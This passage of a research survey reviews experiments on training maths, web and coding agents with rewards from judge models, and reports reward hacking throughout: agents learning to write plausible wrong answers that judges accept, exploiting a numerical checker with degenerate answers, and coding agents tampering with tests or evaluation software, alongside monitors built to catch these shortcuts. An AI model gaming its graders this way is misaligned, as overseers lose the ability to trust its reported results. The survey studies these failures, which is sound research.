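However, the exam has only 20 questions, so the judge's initial disadvantage of 8 points amounts to 1.6 questions, and the agent's gain of 17 points to 3.4. It isn't certain that GPT-4o was worse at integration than the agent at the start. The agent's final lead of 25 points, or five questions, is harder to attribute to luck.

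The same group had already trained the same model with a verifiable reward, and that result serves as an upper reference. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) had the model generate 9,000 variants of problems from past exams, most of them easier than the originals, and trained it on them. A program checked each answer against a numerical calculation at five random points. The model averaged 73% on the 2025 exam over three runs.

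| | Lower reference | Upper reference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the judge's score | 42% | 73% | 81% |
| From the agent's starting score | 50% | 73% | 74% |

The comparison is loose. Both experiments used 9,000 generated problems, but the run with verifiable rewards used batches of 128 instead of 64, and the run with the judge might have scored higher. The 6-point gap between the results is barely more than one exam question. The numerical checker was also imperfect. In early trials, models learned to exploit it with degenerate answers, such as the integral sign itself, until the researchers added filters.

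A larger problem is that the judge's verdicts may not have caused the improvement. Some Qwen models improve on maths tests even when trained with random rewards, and Simonds and colleagues did not run a control to rule this out.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, with rewards from their company's own judge, which is built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. Random rewards, used as a control, added only 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so most of the gain must have come from the judge's verdicts. The judge was far stronger than the agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges, but it does show that Qwen models don't always improve under random rewards.

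### When the judge was the same model

Simonds and colleagues also ran experiments in which a frozen copy of the original model judged the agent. The agent and judge start out equal, so any true improvement in the agent makes it stronger than its judge. The results depended on the task and on the wording of the judge's instructions.

In a puzzle called Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, for example, 7 × 3 − 2 is a solution. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, but under three of the four prompts the researchers tried, a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters found ways to make its judge accept wrong answers. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the agent improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked its answers.

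On simple integrals, the judge wrongly rejected about 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.8. The agent improved throughout, although the false acceptance rate rose slowly. Its score on the Integration Bee exam rose 8 points to 43%, then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge was limiting the agent, but they did not test this with a run that used an updated judge or a checker.

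### More acceptance without more accuracy

The most pessimistic result comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acted as agent and judge, and the judge had no access to the correct answers. In each round of training, the agent wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school word problems, and the judge accepted or rejected each answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the accepted ones.

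After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the agent's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The overall pattern stayed the same after three more rounds.

The agent's 20% accuracy is very low for problems of this kind. Zhou deliberately gave it plenty of room for error by making it reply in a rigid format with its reasoning switched off. When the same model acted as the judge and solved the problems without seeing the agent's answers, it got 93% right. The judge was therefore far better at the task than the agent, but it failed because it tended to accept plausible answers instead of using that ability.

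Even telling the judge to work out the problem itself before scoring hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer first, and accept the agent's answer only if the two matched, cut the false acceptance rate to 1.2%, although the judge could see the agent's answer the whole time.

The agent's mistakes also deceived judges that had taken no part in training.

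| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |

This suggests that the agent learned to write wrong answers that were generally plausible, rather than ones that exploited a quirk of one model. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before, neatly laid out, and contained faulty arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both agent and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none, so chance plays a part in whether an agent finds these answers.

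The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against judges than it looks. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. In another, the judge solved each problem independently and the reward was based on its answers. That reward had almost no false acceptances, yet accuracy stayed essentially flat. Two short rounds of DPO on a model that wasn't allowed to reason could not teach it much mathematics under any reward. The controls do show that the judge's reward caused the inflation, since the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy did not widen in either of them. This setup can hardly show whether the judge also prevented learning.

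Zhou derives a limit on the inflation. The judge can accept at most 100% of answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy. At 20.9% accuracy the limit is 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason normally, it began at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. But an accurate agent can still get wrong answers accepted. By the end of that run, the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

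Having the judge answer first has a drawback when the judge is weaker than its agent. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so false acceptances are rare, but it also rejects correct answers to problems it can't solve. The agent gets no credit for solving those problems, so it can surpass the judge only if what it learns on easier problems carries over. Zhou found a related limit when judges chose among 16 candidate programs for each coding problem. Answering first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of that judge's own programs were wrong.

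### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's starting accuracy | Just under 66.7% | 50% | 21% |
| Judge's own accuracy | 66.7% | 42% | 93% |
| Gain with correct rewards | Over 10 points | 23 points | About 3 points |
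| What the judge reads | Full visible solution | Final answer only | Answer and brief reasoning |
| How it decides | Long reasoning, eight votes | One verdict | One short evaluation |
| Length of training | Well past the peak | Stopped while rising | Two to five rounds of DPO |
| True accuracy | Rose to 72.6%, then fell | Rose to 67% | Flat |

The judge's accuracy at the task doesn't explain the results, because the agent trained with the highest-scoring judge improved the least. This is partly because that agent had little room to improve. Correct rewards would have added only 3 points, so even a good judge would have produced little gain. Wang's experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Correct rewards added at most about 5 points, and none of the 12 pairings of agent and judge gained more than 4 points on held-out problems.

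Starting ability also matters because it affects how many of the accepted answers are wrong. At the start of Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Because the agent was right only a fifth of the time, 72% of the accepted answers were wrong. If the agent had started at 66%, as in the Gemini experiment, only 26% of the answers the same judge accepted would have been wrong. J is the same in both cases, so correct answers have the same advantage on average. But the weaker agent produces many more accepted mistakes for training to reinforce, and has many more chances to find a kind of mistake that the judge accepts more often than correct work.

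The Gemini and GPT-4o experiments most likely had different results because their judges had to check different things. GPT-4o could test an integral by differentiating it, and it saw only the answer, so the agent had nowhere to put invented approval from the judge. Flash Lite had to follow a long argument, which the agent could fill with persuasion, for an answer it often couldn't verify without solving the problem. Hiding the argument isn't enough to protect a judge, because the Countdown agent deceived its judge through the answer alone. Hiding it would also have a drawback on competition problems, where the argument may be the only thing that lets a weaker judge recognize an answer it couldn't have found.

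The judge's procedure also seems to matter. Zhou's judge had to give its scores and explanation in at most 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so it resembled the weakened Flash Lite more than the standard one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar contrast outside mathematics. Agents severely hacked training judges that didn't reason, while agents trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge.

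Training length might account for the rest. The Gemini agent also improved at first, and stopping its run early would have shown only a rise. *Checking the Checkers* describes the same pattern in models that reward themselves for agreeing with their own most common answer. This can work very well on small problem sets, where it raised one model's score on a competition exam from 12.9% to 40.2%. On larger sets with longer training, every such reward in one study collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. GPT-4o may have been a good enough judge of integrals to avoid this, but we can't tell from a run that ended while accuracy was still climbing.

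## What happens when web agents are trained on judged trajectories?

On live websites, researchers have no ground truth to check a judge's verdicts against, so the most trustworthy evidence about web agents comes from copies of websites that researchers run on their own servers. There, a program can check whether the agent posted the comment or filled the cart. Results from live websites are more recent and more impressive, but another language model usually scores them.

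### Judges that can hardly do the task

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether an agent can learn from a judge that is much worse at browsing than the agent. One model invents tasks for a website, and the agent attempts each one in at most ten steps. A frozen judge reads the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and accepts or rejects the attempt. The agent learns to imitate only the accepted trajectories, a method called filtered behaviour cloning.

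The researchers expected this to work because success on such tasks is often easier to recognize than to achieve. Imitation also demands little of the judge. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the share of real successes among the accepted trajectories is

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

If the agent reproduced the accepted trajectories in the same proportions, its new success rate would be the fraction of them that succeeded, so each round would multiply its odds of success by TPR/FPR. Suppose the agent succeeds 18% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4. About 70% of the accepted trajectories would be failures, but the agent's success rate would still rise to 31%.

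The agent was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVa-1.6, which at first completed no tasks. The researchers had it imitate Claude 3 Sonnet's browsing on 85 websites not used in the test. They then trained it with each of three models as the judge, and tested the resulting agents on 208 tasks on self-hosted copies of a map site, a forum and a shop. Programs checked whether the agents completed each task.

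| Judge during training | Judge's own success rate | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (after imitating Claude) | – | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |

The agent trained with the 72-billion-parameter judge started behind its judge and finished 2.1 points ahead, a lead of only about four tasks. The agent trained with the smallest judge was ahead from the start, so its final lead doesn't show that training took it past its judge. Its improvement still matters because it came from the verdicts of a model that could hardly do the tasks. On the map site, that judge completed 0.7% of tasks itself, while the agent trained on its verdicts rose from 15.2% to 20.2%. Across the three runs, the trained agents' success rates differed by 3 points, although the judges' own success rates differed by almost 30.

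Using the weakest judge may still have hurt the agent's performance. On the shop tasks, the agent trained with its verdicts reached 28.6%, while the agent trained with Claude's reached 42.3%. On the forum tasks, the weakest judge's agent did better, 25.0% to 21.1%, but each site had only 50 tasks, so this difference is about two tasks.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of judges. Zhou and colleagues changed both the judge and the model that generated the tasks, and a weaker model may have generated tasks that were easier to judge. The judges' own scores may also understate their abilities. LLaVa went from 0% to 18% just by imitating a model that could use the browser controls, and the same training might have helped Qwen2-VL 7B as much.

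Results on live websites were similar. With Qwen2-VL 7B as judge, the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 21.7%, while the judge's own success rate was 1.4%. Claude 3 Sonnet, rather than the training judge, scored these attempts. In a check on 200 trajectories per agent, human annotators disagreed with 8.6% of Claude's verdicts, but the resulting success rates differed by only 1.7 points on average because the errors went in both directions. The best agent, with 34 billion parameters, reached 33.0%, below Claude's own 42.4%.

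When the same judge, Claude, was given the harder question of whether each individual step brought the agent closer to its goal, training left the agent worse than before. Claude rated single steps too generously, perhaps because recognizing a useful click requires knowing how to do the task. Claude also did badly when asked to write a checking program for each task, often inventing a web address that the agent was supposed to reach, which made most of the tasks impossible.

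The largest lead of an agent over its judge was on phones rather than in web browsers. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent with 1.3 billion parameters to operate Android phones, using verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A typical task was to open an online shop, search for a product and select the first result.

| Tasks | Gemini as agent | Agent before | Agent after |
|---|---|---|---|
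| General | 16.7% | 14.6% | 71.9% |
| Web shopping | 11.5% | 17.7% | 67.2% |

Gemini also scored the test, on 96 tasks of each kind. Success rates based on human annotations were within 3 points of Gemini's for almost every agent, too small a difference to explain a lead of 55 points. So the agent was clearly better than its judge at operating phones, but Gemini was weaker only in this respect. It was a far larger model than the agent, Bai and colleagues had given it examples with human verdicts, and the tasks left obvious evidence on the screen. The study shows how far an agent can surpass a judge that evaluates attempts well even though it operates phones poorly.

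### A judge smaller than its agent

In these experiments, the judge was at least as large as the agent. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct case of a judge smaller than the agent. They trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on 12,200 trajectories from five self-hosted websites, using labels of success or failure based on the rules of the WebArena-Lite benchmark. The judge takes the instruction, the list of actions and the code of the final page as input, and outputs yes or no for whether the attempt succeeded.

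The agents needed a judge because they then practised on new tasks that had no rules for checking success. GPT-4o created these tasks by varying ones the agent had failed, and each of the eight training phases used 500 of them. The final test again used tasks with rules.

| Agent | Original model | After imitating demonstrations | After training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
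| GLM-4 9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

WebRL describes only one judge, so the 70-billion-parameter agent evidently learned from a model about a ninth of its size. This agent gained 26.1 points, compared with 21.8 for the 8-billion-parameter agent. The judge only answers yes or no, so it can't be run as an agent for a direct comparison. The best substitute is the trained agent of the same size, which the larger agent also outperformed. WebRL therefore supports the claim that an agent can surpass a weaker judge, at least when "weaker" means smaller.

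The judge was a weak supervisor only in some respects. It had been trained on correct labels from the same websites, so its verdicts carried information that originally came from mechanical checks. They matched the rules on 80.8% of test trajectories and human labels on 79.4% of another 100. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, given the same inputs, matched on 71.9% and 71.2%. J can't be calculated from these accuracies alone. If only a fifth of the trajectories were successes, a judge that rejected everything would also be about 80% accurate. The agents' gains are better evidence that the verdicts were informative.

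WebRL can't show whether the judge made the agents stop improving too early, because testing this would require repeating the training with verifiable rewards. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on self-hosted websites with rule-based rewards for completing the task. But they used a version of GRPO, while Qi and colleagues used a different algorithm and a changing set of tasks, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the judge.

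### Two judges of the same size, with opposite results

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang and colleagues made the clearest comparison of judges on live websites. Their agent was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. They first collected attempts by a related 235-billion-parameter model, kept those that GPT-4.1 judged successful, and trained the agent to imitate 412 of them from 70 websites. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 2,200 web tasks selected from *WebGym* (2026), a large collection, and produced roughly 54,000 trajectories.

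A typical run needed 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1, which cost about $545. To avoid this cost, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 of the agents' trajectories to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts. They also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge without special training.

The agents were tested on three benchmarks. WebVoyager covers general tasks on popular websites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 websites, and DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks, each with several requirements.

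| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B agent, original | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| 4B agent after imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| 4B agent, GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| 4B agent, distilled 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, original | 61.3% | 38.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| 235B model that gave the demonstrations | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

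The agent trained with the distilled judge did as well on average as the one trained with GPT-4.1 as judge, although it scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. Both agents also beat the much larger model whose attempts they had imitated, so reinforcement learning added something the demonstrations did not contain.

Training with the off-the-shelf judge produced higher rewards than training with the other two, but substantially lower success on Online-Mind2Web. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking. The high reward alone is weak evidence, because a lenient judge gives higher rewards from the start, even without any hacking. The low success is stronger evidence, because the same agent, tasks and algorithm produced large gains with the other judges. The run supports drift, but it doesn't show how much the agent improved before the judge's rewards became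 misleading. Yang and colleagues show training curves for this run, but no full benchmark results or examples of what the agent learned to do.

Both small judges had 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them. The successful one had been trained on thousands of trajectories from agents like the one it would judge.

All of these judges were larger than the agent, presumably including GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. But each was weaker in that it saw only part of an attempt. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model was also a worse web agent than the trained agent, scoring 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web compared with 67.3%.

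It is less certain whether the agent surpassed GPT-4.1, because Yang and colleagues did not run GPT-4.1 as an agent. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4o scored 34.6% and GPT-5 scored 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, both with up to 100 steps per task. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 between those two models, so it would probably score below the agent's 67.0%, but this is a guess.

Even a measured score depends on the software that connects the model to the browser. In *Avenir-Web* (2026), which runs models in a more elaborate system, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 25.7% on Online-Mind2Web, 13 points below its score in OpenWebRL. The two studies may have used different variants of the model, but a gap that large can change whether a judge counts as weaker than its agent.

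### How much the demonstrations contributed

The agent learned less from the judge's verdicts than the difference between 38.7% and 67.3% suggests. Imitating 412 demonstrations had already raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 32.0% to 47.0%, so it was ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning began.

Yang and colleagues also prepared the 8-billion-parameter model in the same way, with 912 demonstrations, and it scored 54.0%. This score is a fairer measure of what a model of the judge's size can do as an agent. The smaller agent started 7 points below it and finished 13 points above it, which is about half the agent's lead in the original scores.

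The demonstrations also affected how much the agent gained from the verdicts. Without them, the agent reached a similar training reward through reinforcement learning, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web stayed about 10 points lower throughout. On the hardest tasks, it gained 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the agent that had imitated demonstrations first. This fits the theory that an agent learns very slowly from verdicts on tasks it almost always fails.

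An agent trained to imitate 1,900 less carefully chosen demonstrations started fairly strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished behind the agent trained on 412. The researchers suspect that heavy imitation made the agent less adaptable. Because a strong start doesn't guarantee a good final result, the demonstrations alone can't explain how the agents finished.

A judge can influence an agent even at this stage. In OpenWebRL, GPT-4.1 chose the demonstrations before it became the training judge. In *Weblica*, the judge also filtered 51,700 trajectories for the agent to imitate. Its verdicts agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time, so some of the accepted demonstrations were probably failures. If such a judge consistently accepts one type of failure, the agent may learn to produce it before it receives any reward.

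### When the score is also a verdict

The success rates in OpenWebRL measure how often a model judged an attempt successful. The judge was GPT-4o on WebVoyager and DeepShop, and OpenAI's o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web. Neither was the training judge, which gives some protection against that judge's errors. But both come from the same company as GPT-4.1 and may miss the same mistakes, as the outside judges did in the maths experiment in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

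The comparison of training curves is more vulnerable to scoring bias, because GPT-4.1 scored both the agent trained on its own verdicts and the agent trained on the verdicts of a model taught to imitate it. The two curves matched closely, which shows that the distilled judge is a good copy of GPT-4.1. But if GPT-4.1 overrated one agent's work, it would have overrated the other's too. The problem is smaller for the agent trained with the off-the-shelf judge, because GPT-4.1 did not supply the training verdicts and gave that agent's work low scores.

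A rough calculation shows how wrong the scores would have to be. With GPT-4.1 as training judge, the agent went from 47% to 67% on Online-Mind2Web. Suppose the scorer accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. The first score then means that the agent really succeeded 45% of the time:

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.47

If the agent made no real progress, the scorer would have to accept 56% of its failures by the end to produce a score of 67%:

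0.8 × 0.45 + 0.56 × 0.55 ≈ 0.67

That is a rise of 36 points in the false acceptance rate. In Li's comparison of four web agents, the best agent's failures had an advantage of only 5 points. Those agents had not trained on a judge's verdicts, so a larger rise is possible here, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gain. If the scorer's error rates stayed the same, the real gain would be 33 points, which is larger than the reported one.

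Some of the agent's new habits also suggest real improvement. It wrote more about why a page was blocked and whether a product met each of the user's requirements. The judge saw only the actions, their results and the final answer, so the agent could not earn a reward by making this reasoning sound thorough. The agent also took fewer steps, 8.9 on average instead of 14.0, but this is harder to interpret because an agent that claims success too early also takes fewer steps.

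Scores for repeated attempts are more fragile than scores for single ones. Yang and colleagues report that the agent succeeded at least once in four attempts on more than 90% of tasks, well above the agent that had only imitated demonstrations. They take this as a sign that it learned a wider range of strategies. But each extra attempt gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake. If it accepts 20% of failures independently, an agent that never succeeds would still score

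1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

The better way to settle the matter is to have people check the attempts that the scorer accepted. The researchers did examine 100 rejected attempts, but these can't reveal false acceptances. Blocked pages and other website problems caused 51 of the failures, while 9 came from unclear tasks or, occasionally, from the scorer rejecting correct work. On the expert-labelled trajectories of AgentRewardBench, 27% of the attempts that the distilled judge accepted were failures. The judge probably did better during training, because the benchmark's trajectories came from different agents and lacked some of the feedback it normally reads.

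Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) scores Online-Mind2Web using the WebJudge procedure with o4-mini and up to 50 screenshots per attempt. Yang and colleagues also use o4-mini, but with a different procedure. *BrowserForge* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter version of WebJudge and reports a rise from 29.3% to 38.0% for a 9-billion-parameter agent. Since the scorer and the browser software both differ, the gap between that 38.0% and OpenWebRL's 67.3% is weak evidence of which training method is better. Comparing two agents under one scorer is more reliable, provided that the scorer is equally lenient to both.

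OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, asks everyone to use o4-mini as the scorer. It also advises them to show the scorer only what the agent did, not what it wrote, presumably because judges tend to accept agents' accounts of their own work. The leaderboard lists human evaluation results separately. The benchmark's creators, Xue, Qi and colleagues, had good reason to be cautious, because when they tested leading agents on it, success rates were drastically lower than those the agents' developers had reported on WebVoyager. Most of the recent agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. Harder tasks explain part of the drop, but developers who choose both the tasks and the scorer also have plenty of room to overstate their agents' success.

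### Signs of decline

Most of these runs give little information about late training. DigiRL used only about 1,500 trajectories for each set of tasks. OpenWebRL's agent was still improving after 80 rounds of updates, and the researchers then trained it on longer attempts instead of continuing until its performance fell. Kenton and colleagues' maths agent also showed no sign of trouble before its peak. These results therefore support the claim that an agent can surpass its judge early in training, but they don't show that it would stay ahead.

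Performance did decline in a few runs, but a weak judge was not clearly the cause. One OpenWebRL experiment reused each batch of trajectories for three updates instead of two. The training reward remained high, while success on the test tasks peaked early and then fell. GPT-4.1 judged both the training and test tasks, so if the agent had found a general way to deceive it, the test score should have stayed high too. More likely, the agent learned something that only worked on its training tasks, or it became unstable from reusing old data. The researchers give the second explanation.

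In the same study, filtered behaviour cloning made the agent worse. Its success on the test tasks declined steadily to below 30%, while the same starting agent trained with GRPO rose above 50%. (These scores exclude attempts that website problems cut short, so they aren't comparable with the benchmark results.) Yet the method had worked for Zhou and colleagues, and a form of it raised an 8-billion-parameter agent from 26.2% to 42.9% on the test tasks of *WebGym*. Imitation never makes a rejected action less likely, so an agent has no direct way to unlearn a bad habit that also appears in accepted trajectories. But this result doesn't show how many of the accepted trajectories were failures, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the judge's errors and how much from the limits of the method.

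In WebRL, agents got worse over time when Qi and colleagues removed a store of past successes from training, which they attribute to forgetting. Success on the map website also rose and then fell while the overall score improved, perhaps because learning the other sites interfered with it. The study's curves show true success but not how many attempts the judge accepted, so we can't tell whether judge hacking caused either decline.

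An agent's success rate on live websites can fall even if the agent doesn't change. Bai and colleagues trained an agent in the first days of June 2024 and tested it again from 7 to 11 June. Its success rate gradually declined as websites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training on new verdicts held steady. A trainer who sees true success fall while the judge's reward stays high would therefore need to retest an old checkpoint on the same day as the current one before blaming the judge.

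## What happens when coding agents are trained on judged work?

Coding agents are easier to study than web agents because researchers can run the agents' code. They can reward an agent with one kind of verdict and then check its work with tests not used in training. The coding studies therefore give better evidence of whether a reward produced real improvement, but most of their judges are as strong as the agent or better informed.

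### Four kinds of grader

Suppose an agent has to fix a calendar that shows the wrong weekday after 29 February. A test suite runs the repaired function on a few dates and compares the results with the right answers. A model judge reads the changed lines, or the whole trajectory, and decides whether the fix is correct. A rubric splits the decision into separate requirements, which helps when appearance matters as well as correctness. The grader can also be an agent that opens the calendar and clicks through the months.

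Coding agents' work is usually judged by running test suites. In the typical setup described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the agent gets a repository and a problem description, and is rewarded for passing tests it can't see.

Unlike a weaker model, a test suite can't fix code itself, but it also can't be persuaded, and it gives the same program the same verdict every time. It can still accept wrong work, because a function may be right on the three dates the suite tests and wrong on a fourth. Experiments that use tests as the reward can therefore show what happens when a reward repeatedly accepts the same mistakes, but not what happens when a judge loses track of an agent's reasoning or believes its final message.

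### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a direct experiment on such mistakes, specifying the main analyses before collecting the data. The agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, wrote short Python programs for 250 problems from the MBPP benchmark. In one set of runs, it earned a reward by passing the benchmark's own tests, about three per problem. In the other set, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per problem instead. Each set had five runs of 400 updates. Zhang then used the larger test suites to score the agents from both sets on problems held back from training.

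The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the agent trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-back problems. Zhang had set a limit of 1.5 points for this loss in advance, and the loss stayed within it, with an upper bound of 0.75. That limit was generous, though, because training added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-back MBPP problems. Even a loss of 0.75 would be at least a quarter of that gain.

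An audit of the untrained model predicted which problems would lead to rewards for wrong programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from this model and measured what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances during training. On problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others. The larger suites are also sometimes wrong, so Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false acceptances and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs.

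These mistakes made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training, so the agent did not drift toward them. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Results were much the same for two other models of similar size. The share still did not grow in runs of 800 updates, although the evidence for one of the two models was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

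The three-kinds example explains why. Convincing failures overtake correct work only if the judge accepts them more often, and a test suite accepts both every time, so the ratio between them stays the same. A model judge that rejects a fifth of correct programs doesn't guarantee this, so Zhang's result is not much reassurance about model judges. Even in Zhang's experiment, in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so all of the positive signal in those groups reinforced mistakes.

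Using a judge to choose among programs can inflate its pass rate even without training. Zhou had a model judge select the best of 16 programs for each problem, and the judge passed its selections 38 percentage points more often than the real tests did. The judge was nearly five times larger than the model that wrote the programs.

### Shortcuts past the tests

An agent working on a real repository can also pass the tests in ways the trainer did not intend, such as finding the published fix or changing the software that grades it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team measured these behaviours in trajectories from Qwen-Turbo, one of its lighter models.

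| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

An honest fix and a copied one get the same test result if both work, but an agent chooses its strategy before it knows whether it will work. Training will therefore favour copying if copying succeeds more often than debugging. The table suggests that this applied mainly to retrieving solutions, because the team had already blocked many of the other shortcuts. The rates are only a rough guide, because training compares attempts at the same task, whereas agents may try different shortcuts on tasks of different difficulty.

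The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checked each trajectory's commands, network access and edits for suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found one. Periodically, a reviewing agent searched recent trajectories for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list of patterns. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

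| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged (clean) | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged (hacked) | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell by 7.7 points while the clean rate rose by 20.3, so a trainer who looked only at the tests would have picked the wrong agent. Without the monitor, the clean rate also dropped sharply late in training, even though the agent kept passing tests.

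The 20-point gain probably overstates how much better the monitored agent became at fixing software, because any flagged attempt counts as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. Running both agents in an environment with no shortcuts would separate their ability to fix software from their habit of taking shortcuts. The monitor also helped measure the result it was meant to improve, so a shortcut it missed counts as clean. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four language models used as monitors caught between 67% and 87% of reward hacking in a coding environment. The Qwen team's monitor works differently, so its miss rate could be higher or lower.

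Tests can also fail honest work, for instance when they check something the task description never mentions. To find such tasks, the team used its repository-exploring judge, which ran on Qwen-Plus or Qwen-Max with several copies voting. When the judge was also shown examples and the reference solution, it recognized more of the tasks whose tests matched their descriptions, reaching 87%. Filtering the training tasks with this judge improved a Qwen-Turbo agent on two of the three SWE-bench versions and made little difference on the third. The judge chose the tasks but never graded the agent's work, so the agent could not learn the judge's mistakes.

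### Rewards from models that read the patch

Some trainers replace or supplement the tests with a judge, a model that reads the agent's work without running it. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with tests alone on software tasks. The agent and the judge both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The judge reads the full trajectory and the patch, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the agent solved the problem.

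| Reward during training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 54.8% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| A poorer judge only | | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the judge alone improved quickly at first but did less well later in training. The agent trained on a reward combining the judge's score with test results did best. That reward is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails, or −0.5 if the agent never finishes. A failed patch can therefore never get a higher reward than one that passes. The judge only affects the ranking of patches with the same test result, which limits the harm its mistakes can do.

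This judge was hardly a weak supervisor, since it had been trained on about 100,000 trajectories, many of them by stronger agents, with labels from real tests. It could also assess work beyond the level of the agent it trained. When it chose one of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. This is good evidence that a judge can recognize better solutions than models of its own size usually produce, but Qwen3-Coder-Max was not trained on the judge's scores.

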